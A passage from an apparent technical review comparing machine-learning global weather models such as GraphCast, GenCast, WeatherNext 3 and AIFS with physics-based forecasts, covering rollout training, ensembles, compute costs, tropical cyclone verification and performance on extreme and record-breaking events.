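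The nodes then exchange information in 16 rounds. In each round, a small network computes a message for every link in the mesh, and each node uses the messages it receives to update its numbers. If the mesh had only 120 km links, information could travel only about 1,900 km in 16 rounds. The team therefore kept the links from all the coarser versions of the mesh. The longest of these links span about 7,000 km.

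Finally, a decoder transfers the result back to the grid as a change to the current state:

next state = current state + predicted change

If the temperature at one point is 15 °C and the predicted change is −1.5 °C, the forecast for six hours ahead is 13.5 °C. For the next step, the model takes this forecast as the current state and the analysis that gave 15 °C as the earlier state. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast.

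This repetition, called a rollout, also feeds the model's errors back into it. A bias of 0.05 degrees per step would add up to 2 degrees after 40 steps if nothing corrected it. Lam and colleagues therefore first trained GraphCast on single steps, then gradually lengthened the training forecasts to 12 steps, or three days, so that the loss included accumulated errors. This improved the longer forecasts but also made them blurrier.

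Rollouts can also drift into states that were not in the network's training data. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) found that variables with natural limits, such as cloud cover, took on increasingly unrealistic values at some grid points in their newer Google model. The team now clips these values to the physical range after every step.

### Pangu-Weather's longer steps

Pangu-Weather starts from a single state of the atmosphere, which it divides into blocks instead of using a mesh (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023, *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*). It treats height as a third dimension, which helps it relate conditions at different levels. The network is a transformer, so for each block it takes a weighted average of information from other blocks, using weights it calculates from the data. Some of its parameters depend on a block's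 position on the Earth, so it can treat the same pattern differently near the equator and near a pole.

Bi and colleagues trained four networks, one each to forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. Each forecast uses the longest steps that fit, so a 56-hour forecast takes two steps of 24 hours, one of 6 and two of 1. A seven-day forecast takes seven steps, compared with 28 for GraphCast, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate. But forecasts for neighbouring hours can come from quite different calculations, since hour 72 takes three steps and hour 71 takes eight. The researchers acknowledge that this can make a forecast inconsistent over time.

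Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast was more accurate than Pangu-Weather on 99.2 percent of the 252 targets that Pangu-Weather's developers had reported, even though Pangu-Weather uses fewer steps. The models also differ in their input, network design and training, so the result does not show which step length is better.

### Fine-tuning on operational analyses

ERA5 data become available several days after the weather they describe, so a live forecast has to start from an operational analysis. If this analysis is consistently 1 degree colder than ERA5 in a mountain valley, a network trained only on ERA5 could treat the difference as a real pool of cold air and wrongly predict that the valley will warm.

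Fine-tuning reduces this problem. Developers continue training the trained network on a smaller set of recent operational analyses, usually with a smaller step size, so that it adjusts to the new data without losing what it learned from the longer record. According to Messori and colleagues, developers have done this for GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) fine-tunes GraphCast on Canada's analysis.

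Each major upgrade of the physics-based system can require more fine-tuning. Before the IFS upgrade of May 2026, ECMWF produced several months of experimental data with the new version. Rasp and colleagues trained WeatherNext 3 on these data as well, along with the first weeks of live data.

### GraphCast compared with HRES

Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast on 2018, a year outside its training data. They compared it with HRES on 69 combinations of variable and pressure level at 20 lead times, from 12 hours to 10 days, or 1,380 targets in all. GraphCast had a lower RMSE on 90.3 percent of the targets, and the difference was statistically significant on 89.9 percent. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, its error was about 7 to 14 percent lower than that of HRES.

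Two choices made the test fairer. First, the team scored GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* does the same, to avoid penalising ECMWF's forecasts for having different biases from ERA5. Second, the team started GraphCast only from ERA5's 06:00 and 18:00 analyses. These include observations made up to three hours later, the same limit as for HRES. The midnight and noon analyses include observations made up to nine hours later, which would have given GraphCast more information about the weather it was predicting. But HRES forecasts from 06:00 and 18:00 stop after 3.75 days, so longer comparisons use HRES forecasts started at midnight or noon.

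HRES outperformed GraphCast mostly in the stratosphere, which had little weight in GraphCast's training loss. When the two highest levels are excluded, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7 percent of the targets. Many of the targets are correlated, however, since a model that predicts temperature well at one level usually does so at the next. The percentage also does not measure how much better GraphCast was.

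Smoother forecasts gave GraphCast an advantage on RMSE, so the team also compared the models after blurring each one's forecasts by the amount that minimized its error. GraphCast still had lower error on 88.0 percent of targets, which suggests that smoothing explains only a small part of its lead. The test does not fully remove the advantage of smoothing, because a fixed filter blurs all features of the same size equally, while a trained network can blur only the uncertain ones.

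The test of Pangu-Weather was less fair to the IFS, because Bi and colleagues scored both models against ERA5, which supplied Pangu-Weather's training data and the starting conditions for its forecasts. Pangu-Weather's five-day error in the height of the 500 hPa surface was about 30 metres, compared with 34 for the IFS. Its forecasts were typically as accurate as IFS forecasts with lead times 10 to 15 hours shorter.

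### Ensembles from diffusion and CRPS training

Unlike GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, Google DeepMind's GenCast uses diffusion to produce an ensemble of forecasts. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which uses a mesh like GraphCast's but advances 12 hours at a time, so a 15-day forecast takes 30 steps. At each step, GenCast turns random noise into a plausible change in the weather, guided by the two previous states.

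An evaluation covering 2019 compared 50 GenCast forecasts with the 50 perturbed members of ECMWF's ensemble (ENS), scoring each system against its own analysis. GenCast had a significantly better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) on 97.2 percent of 1,320 combinations of variable, level and lead time. Most of the exceptions were in the first 36 hours. The gains were often largest in the first three to five days, at 10 to 30 percent for surface variables. Both ensembles were generally well calibrated, with a ratio of spread to error close to 1.

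Price and colleagues also built a version of GenCast without diffusion, which gives a single forecast from each starting state, and made an ensemble by adding noise to the analysis. This ensemble matched or beat ENS on 82 percent of targets, so learning from past weather accounts for much of GenCast's success. But varying only the starting state produced too little spread, the forecasts were blurred, and GenCast beat the ensemble on 99 percent of targets.

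Google's next system, WeatherNext 2, uses a Functional Generative Network (FGN). *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes FGN and compares it with an operational version of GenCast. Developers train FGN with CRPS instead of diffusion. At each six-hour step, the program draws a short list of random numbers, which slightly alter the calculations throughout the network. Because the same numbers affect the whole globe, they can shift the forecasts for neighbouring regions together, even though the loss scores each place separately. WeatherNext 2 also combines four separately trained networks, whose differences reflect uncertainty about the model itself.

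The ensemble version of ECMWF's AIFS, also trained on CRPS, varies the starting state as well. According to Rasp and colleagues, 50 members start from the perturbed states of the physics-based ensemble and a control member starts from the unperturbed state. ECMWF upgraded this system to version 2 on 12 May 2026, together with the IFS.

Wessel and colleagues compared GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with the IFS ensemble under more equal conditions, starting all forecasts from operational ECMWF analyses and scoring them against the same data. For three-day forecasts of temperature over land in 2022, WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 25 percent lower than the raw IFS ensemble, and GenCast's was 17 percent lower. Statistical post-processing, which many weather services apply, lowered the IFS ensemble's own CRPS by 14 percent. This correction removes most of GenCast's lead, while WeatherNext 2 keeps a clearer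 advantage. The result applies only to temperature near the ground, where the raw IFS ensemble has too little spread.

Researchers outside the large companies have also built competitive ensembles. In *ArchesWeatherGen*, Couairon, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a flow-matching network to turn the output of single-forecast models, which need less computing power, into realistic weather states. The resulting ensemble beat ENS on all the headline variables of WeatherBench, a public set of tests for global models.

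### WeatherNext 3

Google released WeatherNext 3 on 3 September 2026 and uses it in Search, Gemini and Maps, according to *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). Rasp and colleagues say it runs operationally, but in their disclaimer they still call WeatherNext an experimental system and refer users to official warnings.

WeatherNext 3 is a larger FGN that produces 64 forecasts for the next 15 days. It gives surface variables every hour on a grid of 0.1 degrees, about as fine as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It also takes in satellite images directly, which allows a new forecast every hour instead of every six. At 14:00 UTC, for example, the latest available analysis is from 06:00, but there are satellite images up to 13:00. The model combines the images from 08:00 to 13:00 with a two-hour HRES forecast valid at 08:00. Hourly updates gained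 two to three hours of lead time for rain compared with running the same model every six hours, mostly early in the forecast.

In tests on 2024, WeatherNext 3 was roughly 5 percent better than WeatherNext 2 for variables above the surface, equivalent to about six more hours of lead time. It came out a little over a year after WeatherNext 2, whereas physics-based forecasts have traditionally gained about one day of lead time per decade. In the WeatherNext team's comparison with version 2 of the AIFS ensemble, from 1 July to 11 August 2026, WeatherNext 3 was about 10 percent better above the surface in the first week of the forecast. However, six weeks is a short test, and each system was scored against a different version of ECMWF's analysis.

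A separate output of WeatherNext 3 predicts temperature and humidity at any place from the surrounding weather, the elevation and whether the place is on land. Rasp and colleagues tested it on airport stations left out of training. For short lead times, its temperature CRPS was up to 30 percent lower than that of WeatherNext 2 and 40 percent lower than that of ENS. Part of this gain comes from learning local corrections from station data, as post-processing does. The competing forecasts had only a simple adjustment for height, so the test does not show how WeatherNext 3 compares with a fully post-processed ensemble.

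For rain, the size of the improvement depends on the measurements used to check it. At early lead times, the CRPS was up to 60 percent lower than for the older global models against a satellite-based product, 30 percent lower against US radar and 10 percent lower against rain gauges. The satellite product was also a training target, so radar and gauges are more independent checks. Most of the improvement was in separating light rain from no rain. The team did not score thresholds above 4 mm in six hours because there were too few heavier events, so these results provide little evidence of how well the model predicts rain that causes floods.

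### Speed and computing cost

This table sets the cost of training beside the cost of producing a forecast. TPUs are Google's processors for neural networks:

| System | Training | Producing a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | about 4 weeks on 32 TPUs | 10 days in under a minute on one TPU |
| Pangu-Weather | about 16 days on 192 graphics processors for each of four networks | 1.4 seconds on one graphics processor |
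| GenCast | not compared here | one 15-day member in about 8 minutes on one TPU |
| WeatherNext 3 | about 13.7 chip-years for two networks | one 15-day member in about 6.3 minutes on four TPUs |
| HRES, as of 2022 | no network to train | 10 days in about an hour on 11,664 processor cores |

The figures come from the developers' papers and are for different hardware, so they allow only a rough comparison. HRES also calculates far more detail than GraphCast. Newer data-driven models have lost some of the early speed advantage because they use finer grids and ensembles. At the stated speed, running 64 members of WeatherNext 3 every hour would need about 27 TPUs running continuously. None of these figures include the computing needed to produce the analysis.

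### Coarse grids and missing variables

Most of these models are coarse in time as well as in space. GraphCast forecasts the weather only at six-hour intervals and GenCast at 12-hour intervals, so the strongest wind in a fast-moving storm may occur between time steps. WeatherNext 3 has finer surface fields, but above the surface it still uses a 0.25-degree grid and 13 pressure levels.

Rain is the most important gap in these models for flood forecasting. Pangu-Weather does not predict it. GraphCast and GenCast do, but their developers left it out of the headline comparisons because they did not trust ERA5's rainfall data, so the figures of 90 and 97.2 percent do not cover rain. Google's models also did not predict cloud cover or solar radiation until WeatherNext 3, and the team withheld one of its radiation forecasts because it was much less accurate than expected.

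### Broken physical balances

In large weather systems away from the equator and above the friction near the ground, the wind is close to a balance between the pressure force and the effect of the Earth's rotation:

wind speed = pressure gradient / (air density × Coriolis parameter)

The equations in a physics-based model connect wind and pressure, so a change in one affects the other. At 50 degrees north, for example, a pressure difference of 2 hPa over 100 km corresponds to a wind of about 15 metres per second. The wind speed also depends on latitude through the Coriolis parameter, which measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. A data-driven model predicts wind and pressure as separate outputs, and only patterns learned from the training data keep them consistent.

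Messori and colleagues cite forecasts of windstorm Poly in which the regional data-driven model Bris missed the strongest winds near the storm's centre and violated key dynamical balances. This single case from a regional model does not show how often global models fail in the same way.

Individual rain forecasts from WeatherNext 3 also contain faint hexagons that match the model's internal mesh. In its station output, a single ensemble member may be too warm or too cold across the whole globe, then jump to a different bias when the next six-hour block begins. These faults arise because the model is trained on CRPS, which does not measure how values at different places and times combine. Medians and probabilities are mostly unaffected, but the faults could matter to a user who needs one coherent sequence of weather. Rasp and colleagues found no systematic loss of skill for six-hour rainfall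 totals over larger areas, which matter for rivers.

### Starting directly from observations

Lam and colleagues say that GraphCast should not be regarded as a replacement for traditional forecasting, because it depends on data produced by a physics-based system. This dependence passes on that system's biases and causes a delay. ECMWF produces a global analysis every six hours and needs time to collect and process observations, so the latest available analysis is always 6 to 12 hours old.

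Some newer models learn to produce the analysis from observations. Others skip the analysis and predict future observations. One of these is AIFS-DOP, a 2026 version of AIFS that makes medium-range forecasts from observations alone. Rasp and colleagues consider the results promising, but say that most global models of this kind either are not operational or have a coarser grid than physics-based systems.

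WeatherNext 3 still starts from an analysis, to which it adds satellite images, and it learns from station reports without using them as input. Observations alone are difficult to use because weather stations are concentrated in Europe and North America. Early versions of the model's station output had strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans. The team greatly reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations at random locations to every hour of training data, with values taken from ERA5 or HRES. Forecasts did not get worse at the real stations held out for testing, but few of those stations are in the regions that needed the correction.

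## Tropical cyclone track and intensity

Forecasters of tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, predict the path of a storm's centre (its track) and its highest sustained wind (its intensity). Global data-driven models now forecast tracks very well, but most still underestimate intensity. The main exception is a Google DeepMind model whose training data include records of past cyclones.

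### Steering winds and the storm's core

Large-scale winds steer a cyclone. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) gives an example from the US Gulf coast on 8 October 2026. High pressure east of the Bahamas was building westward and strengthening the southerly wind over the eastern Gulf, while a trough of low pressure was growing over east Texas. Forecasters expected these systems together to turn Isaias from the east-northeast toward the north. Such features are hundreds of kilometres wide or more, so a model with a 0.25-degree grid can represent them well, and some smoothing does little harm.

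Peak wind depends on the eyewall, a ring of thunderstorms around the centre that may be only a few tens of kilometres across. On the same morning, the eyewall of Isaias repeatedly formed and broke up. Water at 30 °C favoured strengthening, but the wind changed with height by about 20 knots (37 km/h), and this wind shear was tilting the storm.

A coarse grid cannot show the full strength of such a core. Suppose 120-knot winds fill half of a grid cell 28 km wide and 60-knot winds fill the rest. The cell's average is 90 knots, so even a perfect forecast of that average is 30 knots below the peak.

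### Tracking a storm and choosing the reference

A gridded forecast contains wind and pressure but no list of storms, so evaluators run a tracking program to find them. A typical tracker starts from the storm's reported position and finds the nearby minimum in sea-level pressure or maximum in vorticity. It repeats the search at each later time step, near the position expected from the storm's motion, and records the strongest wind around the centre. The tracker loses a forecast storm that becomes too weak, so a fair comparison uses only the cases for which every model has a forecast track.

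Forecasts are usually verified against the best track, a smoothed estimate of the storm's position and intensity that forecasters compile afterward from all available observations. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecast Verification Report* that the best-track position of a well-defined eye can be off by 5 to 10 miles or more because the record leaves out brief wobbles.

Cyclones are generally weaker in a reanalysis such as ERA5 than in the best track, so the choice of reference can change which model scores better. For example, if a storm's winds are 120 knots in the best track and 85 in ERA5, a data-driven forecast of 88 knots has an error of 3 knots against ERA5 and 32 against the best track. A physics-based forecast of 105 knots has an error of 20 knots against ERA5 and 15 against the best track. Messori and colleagues warn of such reversals, citing a 2024 study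 of FuXi by Zhong and colleagues.

### How the National Hurricane Center scores forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues forecasts up to five days ahead, every six hours, for each cyclone in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. After the season, it compares its forecasts and those of the main models with the best track. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual centres. Intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and actual peak wind. The NHC measures skill against simple statistical forecasts based on past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour.

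Most physics-based models finish too late for forecasters to use in the current forecast, so NHC takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's present position and intensity. If the previous run predicted 60-knot winds for a storm that now has 90-knot winds, the shift removes that 30-knot error at the start of the forecast. The scores below are for these adjusted forecasts.

### The 2025 season

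NHC first used data-driven models in its real-time forecasting in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues compared the mean of DeepMind's ensemble with the official forecasts and other guidance. HCCA is a weighted combination of models that corrects for their past biases. The table gives average track errors in kilometres, converted from nautical miles:

| Basin | Forecast | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
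|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | DeepMind ensemble mean | 49 | 77 | 123 | 207 | 321 |
| | Official NHC forecast | 58 | 91 | 151 | 211 | 312 |
| | HCCA | 58 | 97 | 162 | 219 | 301 |
| | ECMWF physics-based model | 70 | 121 | 190 | 234 | 323 |
| | US physics-based ensemble mean | 74 | 127 | 186 | 271 | 356 |
| | *Number of forecasts* | *170* | *135* | *103* | *78* | *59* |
| Eastern Pacific | DeepMind ensemble mean | 51 | 72 | 84 | 105 | 162 |
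| | Official NHC forecast | 51 | 76 | 97 | 144 | 207 |
| | HCCA | 49 | 80 | 106 | 151 | 225 |
| | ECMWF physics-based model | 65 | 100 | 131 | 185 | 252 |
| | US physics-based ensemble mean | 57 | 95 | 143 | 223 | 306 |
| | *Number of forecasts* | *157* | *116* | *87* | *66* | *49* |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's track errors were 15 to 18 percent lower than the official forecasts' from one to three days ahead, but slightly higher at five days. In the eastern Pacific, the improvement came at longer lead times and reached 27 percent at four days. The table compares DeepMind's ensemble mean with a single forecast from ECMWF's model, which favors DeepMind because an ensemble mean usually has a smaller average error. The US ensemble mean has the same advantage, but DeepMind's errors were smaller at every lead time shown.

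The 59 five-day forecasts for the Atlantic came from about a dozen storms at most, and forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of forecasts. A 3 percent difference at five days could easily be chance. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's forecasts were not yet available.

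For intensity, the comparison includes HAFS-A, a US physics-based model designed for hurricanes. These are average errors in knots:

| Forecast | Atlantic, 24 h | 72 h | 120 h | Eastern Pacific, 24 h | 72 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind ensemble mean | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| Official NHC forecast | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| HAFS-A | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
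| US global physics-based model (GFS) | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 11.4 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| Statistical reference | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 | 11.7 | 19.3 | 24.3 |
| *Number of forecasts* | *174* | *104* | *59* | *157* | *87* | *49* |

DeepMind's model roughly matched the official intensity forecasts in the Atlantic but was less accurate than them in the eastern Pacific, where HAFS-A did best at four and five days. Even after the adjustment for starting intensity, ECMWF's global model was hardly better than the statistical reference in the Atlantic and was worse in the eastern Pacific. Physics-based models can therefore also forecast intensity poorly.

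Average errors can also hide how well a model forecasts rapid intensification, a rise in peak wind of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, which can turn a moderate storm into a major hurricane with little warning. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, accounting for about 10 percent of all forecasts. Over 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts had a higher hit rate and critical success index for these episodes than the models NHC compared them with. DeepMind introduced its cyclone model only in June 2025, so this three-season comparison does not test it.

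### Results from 2026

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) published its 2025 verification on 30 March 2026, and the figures for 2026 are still preliminary. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports results up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, the five-day track errors of DeepMind's model were up to 30 percent lower than those of the official forecasts. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, while those of HCCA, a consensus model, were the most accurate.

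These results come from an unusual season. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports ten Atlantic named storms but only one hurricane, Isaias in October. The figures to early September therefore include no Atlantic hurricanes, so they provide little evidence about intensity forecasts for strong storms there.

The official forecasts are also no longer independent of the model. In August 2026, the National Hurricane Center's official track for the storm Iselle was very close to the HCCA and DeepMind tracks, according to its forecast discussion. When forecasters follow the model, its lead over the official forecasts shrinks, so comparing the two may understate how much the model adds to the older guidance.

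Forecasters want steady forecasts as well as accurate ones, because a forecast that swings back and forth is hard to use for decisions such as evacuations. Lowry notes that NHC accepts some loss of accuracy for steadier forecasts. DeepMind had much lower track errors than its competitors for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, but its early forecasts shifted far more from run to run than the official ones.

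### Hurricane Isaias

Conventional models first predicted that Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted a track towards the western Florida Panhandle (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). NHC moved its forecast east on 7 October but kept it west of DeepMind's. Isaias made landfall near Destin, in the Panhandle, on the evening of 9 October with winds of about 90 knots (EconoTimes, *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East*, 2026).

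The official forecast issued about 40 hours before landfall gave more weight to DeepMind and HCCA than to other guidance. A straight line between its predicted positions crosses the coast roughly 100 km west of Destin. The forecast predicted a peak of 95 knots, but the storm reached about 105.

*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes how HurriLab, a weather technology company, compared ensemble forecasts using the fair energy score. This score applies the CRPS formula to distances on a map and adjusts for ensemble size. DeepMind's ensembles scored best, followed by the data-driven ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service. The physics-based ensembles from the same two centres scored worst, predicting landfall too far west and at least 24 hours late. Three days ahead, DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. However,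 NHC's director said that the official forecast predicted intensity better than DeepMind's model did.

Isaias alone cannot establish a general ranking, because all the forecasts for it depended on the same ridge and trough, so a model that handled them well would be right many times in a row. The storm was also an unusually bad case for the physics-based ensembles, whose track errors were more than double their five-year average. During Hurricane Melissa in 2025, DeepMind's track forecasts were only comparable to or slightly better than the official ones, according to NOAA slides.

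A single landfall is also not enough to test calibration, which requires many forecasts. The Isaias result is useful mainly because it agrees with the track results from two seasons.

### Why data-driven models differ on intensity

Tests of other data-driven models show a different pattern from DeepMind's record. Messori and colleagues cite a comparison of FuXi with HRES using the best track (Zhong et al., 2024) and a study of Hurricane Helene of 2024 (Sudler et al., 2026). ECMWF's AIFS had good track forecasts in 2025 but, according to Lowry, essentially negative skill on intensity.

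| Data-driven model | Test | Intensity result |
|---|---|---|
| FuXi and FuXi-Extreme | best track, compared with HRES | worse than HRES |
| Three models | Hurricane Helene, compared with GFS | storm too weak, unlike in GFS; similar tracks |
| AIFS | 2025 season, compared with a simple reference | essentially no skill |
| DeepMind's cyclone model | 104 Atlantic forecasts at 72 hours in 2025, compared with GFS | error of 14.6 knots, against 25.8 for GFS |

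GFS outperformed three data-driven models on Helene's intensity but performed clearly worse than DeepMind's model over a season. This difference is too large to ignore, but the tests cover different storms and years, so they do not rank the models precisely. Helene is also a single case, with the same limits as Isaias.

FuXi-Extreme uses diffusion to sharpen FuXi's surface forecasts. It beat HRES on extreme wind in global tests but still underperformed it on cyclone intensity. Finer detail alone is not enough to predict intensity well, because a network that learns that detail from a reanalysis has no examples of the peak winds missing from the reanalysis.

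DeepMind changed the training data for WeatherNext Cyclones, which learns from both global analyses and a worldwide database of past cyclones (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*). The analyses show the surrounding weather and a weakened version of each storm, while the database gives the storm's estimated real strength. The model can therefore learn that a broad 60-knot circulation on the grid, in certain surroundings, usually belongs to a storm with 100-knot winds, even if the grid is too coarse to show the eyewall.

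The model's release page, *WeatherNext Cyclones*, describes the network design as identical to that of WeatherNext 2, an FGN, except for one missing wind output. The version used in 2025 was trained on data through 2024, so the 2025 season tested it on storms outside its training data.

Alet and colleagues report that DeepMind's model gained an average of a day or more of lead time over leading operational models in forecasting the track, intensity and size of cyclones from 2023 to 2025. NHC's track figures partly support this. In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's error at 72 hours was about the same as that of ECMWF's physics-based model at 48 hours, but its advantage had almost disappeared by 120 hours. In the eastern Pacific, its error at 96 hours was close to ECMWF's at 48 hours. NHC scores every model by the same rules, but its figures are not a fully independent check because Cangialosi,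 Martinez and Franklin are also co-authors of the DeepMind paper.

ECMWF has since tried a simpler remedy. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned correction for AIFS's persistent tendency to forecast storms that are too weak. In tests on 2025 cyclones, it cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size, according to Lowry. This suggests that AIFS's forecasts already contained much of the information needed to estimate a storm's strength. So far, the correction applies only to the single AIFS forecast, so storms in the AIFS ensemble are still likely to be too weak.

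DeepMind's model scored well on average in 2025, but those scores do not show how well it would forecast a cyclone stronger than any in its training data. Researchers can test this by withholding strong cyclones from training and then evaluating the model on them.

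## Extreme and record-breaking heat, cold, wind and rain

Data-driven models compete well with physics-based ones on extremes that have precedents in the training data. A model trained on 1979 to 2017, for example, has about 60 examples of July days in the hottest 5 percent at any one place. For a July day hotter than all of these, it has no local example and must extrapolate or rely on similar weather elsewhere. Performance on such records is disputed, and the two largest studies reach opposite conclusions.

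### Extremes with precedents

Messori and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed comparisons of data-driven and physics-based forecasts of extremes on 30 October 2026. They screened 646 papers and kept 73, many of which test hybrid models. They left preprints out of the formal review, so it omits some of the newest results. For extremes within the range of the training data, they found this pattern:

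| Hazard | Data-driven models usually better | Physics-based models usually better |
|---|---|---|
| Heat and cold | tropics, summer heat, short to medium lead times | high latitudes, many land points at longer lead times |
| Strong wind | scores at individual grid points in some regions | peak winds in storms, strength of jets |
| Heavy rain | models with fine grids, location of the heaviest rain | single forecasts at extreme thresholds |
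| Any extreme, sub-seasonal range | longer lead times | shorter lead times, cold waves, atypical events |

The evidence is most systematic for temperature and wind. In a 2024 test by Olivetti and Messori, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had smaller errors on extremes than HRES in the first days of the forecast but did comparatively worse after five to seven days. For temperature extremes, they were more accurate than HRES in the tropics but less accurate at higher latitudes. The training loss may partly explain this difference by latitude, because it weights each grid cell by area and cells shrink toward the poles. An error in one cell at 60 degrees north counts half as much as the same error at the equator.

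Two studies of the Texas freeze of February 2021 reached different results, but neither refutes the other because they compared different data-driven models with different physics-based benchmarks. Huang and colleagues found that Microsoft's Aurora matched the American GFS one day ahead but fell increasingly behind it by day seven. Pasche and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat HRES at several lead times.

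For wind, grid resolution matters as much as the type of model. Over Norway, the regional data-driven model Bris forecast strong winds better than the IFS, but the regional physics-based model MEPS forecast the strongest winds better than Bris. In California, global data-driven models predicted station winds about as well as HRES and GFS, but all of them did clearly worse than West-WRF, a physics-based model with a much finer grid.

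Results for rain depend heavily on the score used. In Bangladesh, GraphCast had the lowest RMSE for rainfall one to three days ahead, but for extreme amounts it had a lower critical success index (CSI) and more false alarms than the ECMWF and GFS models. FuXi-Extreme beat HRES on CSI for extreme rain worldwide. Another team refined FuXi's rain forecasts to a 1 km grid over China, and the refined forecasts also outperformed HRES, but every model in that test underestimated the most intense rain.

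Most of these studies test single forecasts, and only a few test ensembles. In its developers' own evaluation, GenCast's ensemble had better Brier scores than ECMWF's for extreme heat, cold and wind.

### ECMWF's tests of AIFS

*Forecasting extremes* (Gascón, Haiden and Vannière, 2026) describes how ECMWF compared extreme-weather forecasts from its data-driven model, AIFS, with those from two versions of its physics-based model, the operational 9 km IFS and an experimental 4.4 km version. ECMWF checked the forecasts against weather station observations, which avoids having to choose between two analyses as the reference. A value counts as extreme if it passes either a chosen percentile of the station's own record or a fixed threshold, such as 50 mm of rain in 24 hours.

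The main score is a threshold-weighted error, which ignores differences on the ordinary side of the threshold.

AIFS did much better than the IFS on extreme cold over flat parts of Europe, mainly because it produced far fewer false alarms (Gascón, *Comparing AIFS and high-resolution IFS (4.4km) simulations for 2-m temperature extremes*, 2026). Mountains gave a mixed result. These are the average errors at three example stations in winter, three days ahead, where a positive number means the forecast was too warm:

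| Station | AIFS | 9 km IFS |
|---|---|---|
| Flat land, 383 m | +1.3 °C | −0.6 °C |
| Valley, 283 m | +5.0 °C | +1.9 °C |
| Same valley, midnight UTC only | +5.3 °C | +0.6 °C |
| Mountain top, 2,511 m | −1.4 °C | −4.6 °C |

On calm winter nights, cold air drains into valleys and collects there. AIFS missed this cold pool completely. Its grid points are about 28 km apart, so one value represents both the valley floor and the slopes above it. The 4.4 km version of the physics-based model reduced the error on the mountain top to −3.2 °C, but it did not help in valleys, where it mixed the air too much.

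For extreme heat in mountainous areas, AIFS had slightly more hits than the IFS but many more false alarms, because its forecasts were too warm. Checking the forecasts only on days when extreme heat occurred would not have revealed the false alarms.

An earlier presentation, Gascón's *Did you ever wonder which model to use?*, also compared AIFS with the 4.4 km model on rain and wind. Over the full year, AIFS did better on extreme rain over flat land, and the physics-based model did better in mountains. The physics-based model also did better on extreme wind in mountains in every season. These are qualitative judgements from case studies, so they are weaker evidence than the station scores.

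ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* lists a tendency to underestimate the strongest winds around both tropical and mid-latitude cyclones. It attributes weak small-scale extremes to the coarse grid and to smoothing from the training loss. The ensemble version of AIFS avoids most of the smoothing but still uses the coarse grid. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, some extreme events such as windstorms still appear weaker in it than in the IFS ensemble. The same problem occurs with rain. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm in 24 hours to the southern Alps. About two days ahead, both ensembles predicted the location of the rain well but underestimated the peak, and ECMWF found that AIFS underestimated it more.

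The AIFS ensemble has a clearer advantage in avoiding large temperature errors. In winter forecasts made five days ahead for areas outside the tropics, it typically made 10 to 20 percent fewer of these errors than the IFS ensemble, according to Haiden (2026), although it was not always better over Europe.

### The records of 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, made the most comprehensive test of single forecasts on records. They took ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, the training period of most of the models, and found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in every land grid cell for each calendar month. Any later value beyond that limit counts as a record:

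heat record in cell s and month m: temperature > largest value in s during month m, 1979–2017

If the highest July temperature in a cell was 38.2 °C, every higher value at midnight or noon UTC in July 2020 counts as a record, even on successive days. The team did not raise the threshold after a new record, because the models were not retrained in between.

This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. The study covers 244,450 land cells, excluding Antarctica, at two times a day. Heat records make up about 0.09 percent of all cases, so a model could fail on all of them with hardly any effect on its overall RMSE.

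Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather all predicted wind better. For record-breaking events alone, HRES beat all three data-driven models on heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first days of the forecast and shrank after day five.

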